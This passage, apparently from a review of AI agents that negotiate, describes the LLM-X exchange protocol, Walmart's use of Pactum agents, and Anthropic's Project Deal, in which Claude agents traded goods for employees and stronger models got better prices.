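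*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange that supports alternating offers directly. Each offer states how long it is valid, and a program checks every counter-proposal against the deadline before delivering it. The tests used scripted agents and a procedure in which one agent invites offers from several others, so they show little about how language models would bargain on the exchange.

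### Agents trading real goods

Companies already use agents to negotiate purchases. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the most detailed first-hand account of agents bargaining with each other over real goods. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them on Slack. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without asking the employees for approval, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

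The agents had no fixed protocol. The software gave them turns at random, and several could bid for the same item, but individual exchanges often looked like alternating offers. For example, one agent asked $75 for a folding bike, another offered $55, the first proposed $65 and the second accepted. This sequence satisfies the alternation and latest-offer rules, although the software did not enforce them.

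Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which a weaker model bargained for some people. The same bike sold for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 was the seller's agent and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was. On average, Opus got $2.68 more for an item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair.
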